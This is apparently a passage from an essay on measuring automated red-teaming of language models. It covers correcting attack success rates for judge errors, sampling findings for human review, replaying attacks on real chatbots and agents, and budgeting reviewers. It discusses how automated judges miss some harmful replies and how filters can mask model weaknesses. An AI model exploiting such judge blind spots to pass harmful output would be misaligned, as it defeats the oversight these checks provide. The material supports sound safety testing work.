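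- **The test recognises every real success.** If it recognised only 90% of them, the estimate would rise to 54%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the general formula, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator and first published in 1978: $\rho=(p+q_0-1)/(q_0+q_1-1)$. Here $p$ is the reported rate, $q_1$ is the share of real successes that the test recognises, and $q_0$ is the share of failures that it correctly rejects.
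- **The search is fooled equally often on both targets.** If the real target's style produced spurious successes on 40% of requests instead of 25%, the real rate would be 33%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns about borrowing error rates from one model to correct another's results, because the formula divides any mismatch by $q_0+q_1-1$. When that number is 0.2, a mismatch of 5 points can shift the estimate by up to 25.
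- **Spurious and real successes are independent across requests.** If they never occurred on the same request, the real rate would be 35%. If every request that could fool the judge also had a real success, it would be 60%.

The 47% is also subject to sampling error. With 100 requests in each run, its 95% interval is roughly 33% to 61%. The estimate implies that about 13 of the 60 successes are spurious, but it doesn't identify which ones.

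### Reading a random sample

People can estimate the share of real findings without a control. Suppose they read 100 findings chosen at random from a list of 10,000 and judge 30 to be real. A common formula for the 95% interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

with $\hat p=0.30$, $n=100$ and $z=1.96$. It gives about 22% to 40%, so between 2,200 and 4,000 of the 10,000 findings are probably real. Reading 400 would narrow the interval to about 26% to 35%.

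The sample has to be random rather than drawn from the highest-scoring findings, where the judge's errors are likely to be concentrated. The interval applies only to this list. If the 10,000 findings are variations on 20 tricks, the next run might find different tricks and have a very different share of real findings.

If the control run described above came from the same search, the two estimates would conflict. The control implies that 78% of successful requests (47 of every 60) are real, while the readers judged 30% of findings to be real. The difference between counting requests and counting findings could explain some of the gap. But a gap this large would suggest that the real target produced more misleading replies than the control did, and I would trust the readers over the control.

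Human labels also contain errors. In the audit by Lee, Moon and colleagues, the 13% figure came from the final label after two people had read each reply. Counting a reply as harmful if either person thought so would have raised the figure to 33%, and requiring both to agree would have lowered it to zero. The tester should decide how to settle disagreements before anyone starts reading, and report how often the readers disagreed.

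Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend publishing the share of false findings next to the ASR, which would let readers see both numbers at once.

### Trying the attack on the real system

For a chatbot, the last check can be as simple as sending the prompt through the public product with all filters on. For an agent, the tester can use accounts and data created for the test, as long as the action is easy to undo. The vending machine that GPT-Red attacked was a good choice because a wrong price costs little. An attack that could delete customers' files or reach outsiders should be tested in an isolated copy of the system.

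A tester who can run only ten trials on the real system could borrow from the transferability approach of Mouret and colleagues and choose the ten findings that differ most from each other. If, for example, all the attacks that used a calendar tool successfully in the test fail on the real system, the simulated calendar is probably inaccurate. This use of real trials is also a proposal, with no published test in red-teaming.

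An attack's failure on the real system also needs an explanation. If a filter in the product blocked the attack, the underlying model still has the weakness, and another company that uses the model without that filter would be exposed.

### Could strict checks hide real weaknesses?

Validation checks could discard real findings if testers required every finding to pass all of them. Suppose four checks each let through 90% of the real findings. If their errors are independent, only about 66% of the real findings pass all four. For a model that might help with a biological weapon, losing a third of the real findings would be much worse than keeping some false ones on the list.

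The remedy is to label each finding with its check results. A finding that fails a replay stays in the record, and the tester decides which labels justify a person's time. A finding is worth reading when the chance that it is real, multiplied by the cost of missing it, exceeds the cost of reading it. If reading costs $20 and missing a weakness would cost $20,000, any finding with more than a 0.1% chance of being real is worth reading.

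Grading rounds on more than two levels also helps. *ACEA* (2026), a system in which attacking and defending models compete, counts a round as partial if the attacker misses its goal but the target discloses other confidential material. An earlier version recorded only two yes-or-no outcomes, and the score for one thirty-round contest added up to only 27. Where it can, *ACEA* also specifies evidence in advance, such as a string that should never leave the system. If the string appears, that decides the round without a language model's judgment. Such a check is strict but doesn't hide weaknesses of the kind it covers.

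The objection is strongest for harm that no judge notices. The people in the Jev audit found ten harmful replies that Jev had confidently passed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught no more than one of them, although the true share is uncertain because there were so few cases and the readers often disagreed. Loosening the threshold for a second judge would do little to catch replies like these. People also have to read some of the rejected attempts, but even if they read 100 at random and find nothing, up to about 3% of the rejected attempts could still be real, or 3,000 out of 100,000. It makes sense to read more of the attempts on which judges disagreed or the target's reply was cut off.

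### Can developers afford the human checks?

Having people read a sample of the findings is mostly enough to estimate the search's precision. The width of the confidence interval depends on how many findings they read and hardly at all on how many the search reported. At five minutes per finding, two readers who each read the same 100 findings need about 17 hours in total, whether the search reported 2,000 successes or 2 million, which is little work for a company that has just trained an attacker.

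Testers can also narrow the interval around the corrected estimate by choosing how to divide the labels between good and bad outcomes, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a way to do this. In the Rogan–Gladen formula, an error in the false-positive rate matters $(1-\rho)/\rho$ times as much as an equal error in the share of real successes the judge recognises. When one attempt in 20 is a real success ($\rho = 0.05$), that ratio is 19, so most of the labels should go to harmless replies.

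The cost of human review matters more when only a specialist can judge the answer. A chemist's time is expensive, and few chemists want to spend a week reading possible poison recipes. Engineers also can't learn which findings to fix by checking only a sample. They can group similar attacks and have someone read a few from each group, which takes far less time than reading everything, but the reader could miss a rare real attack grouped with harmless ones.
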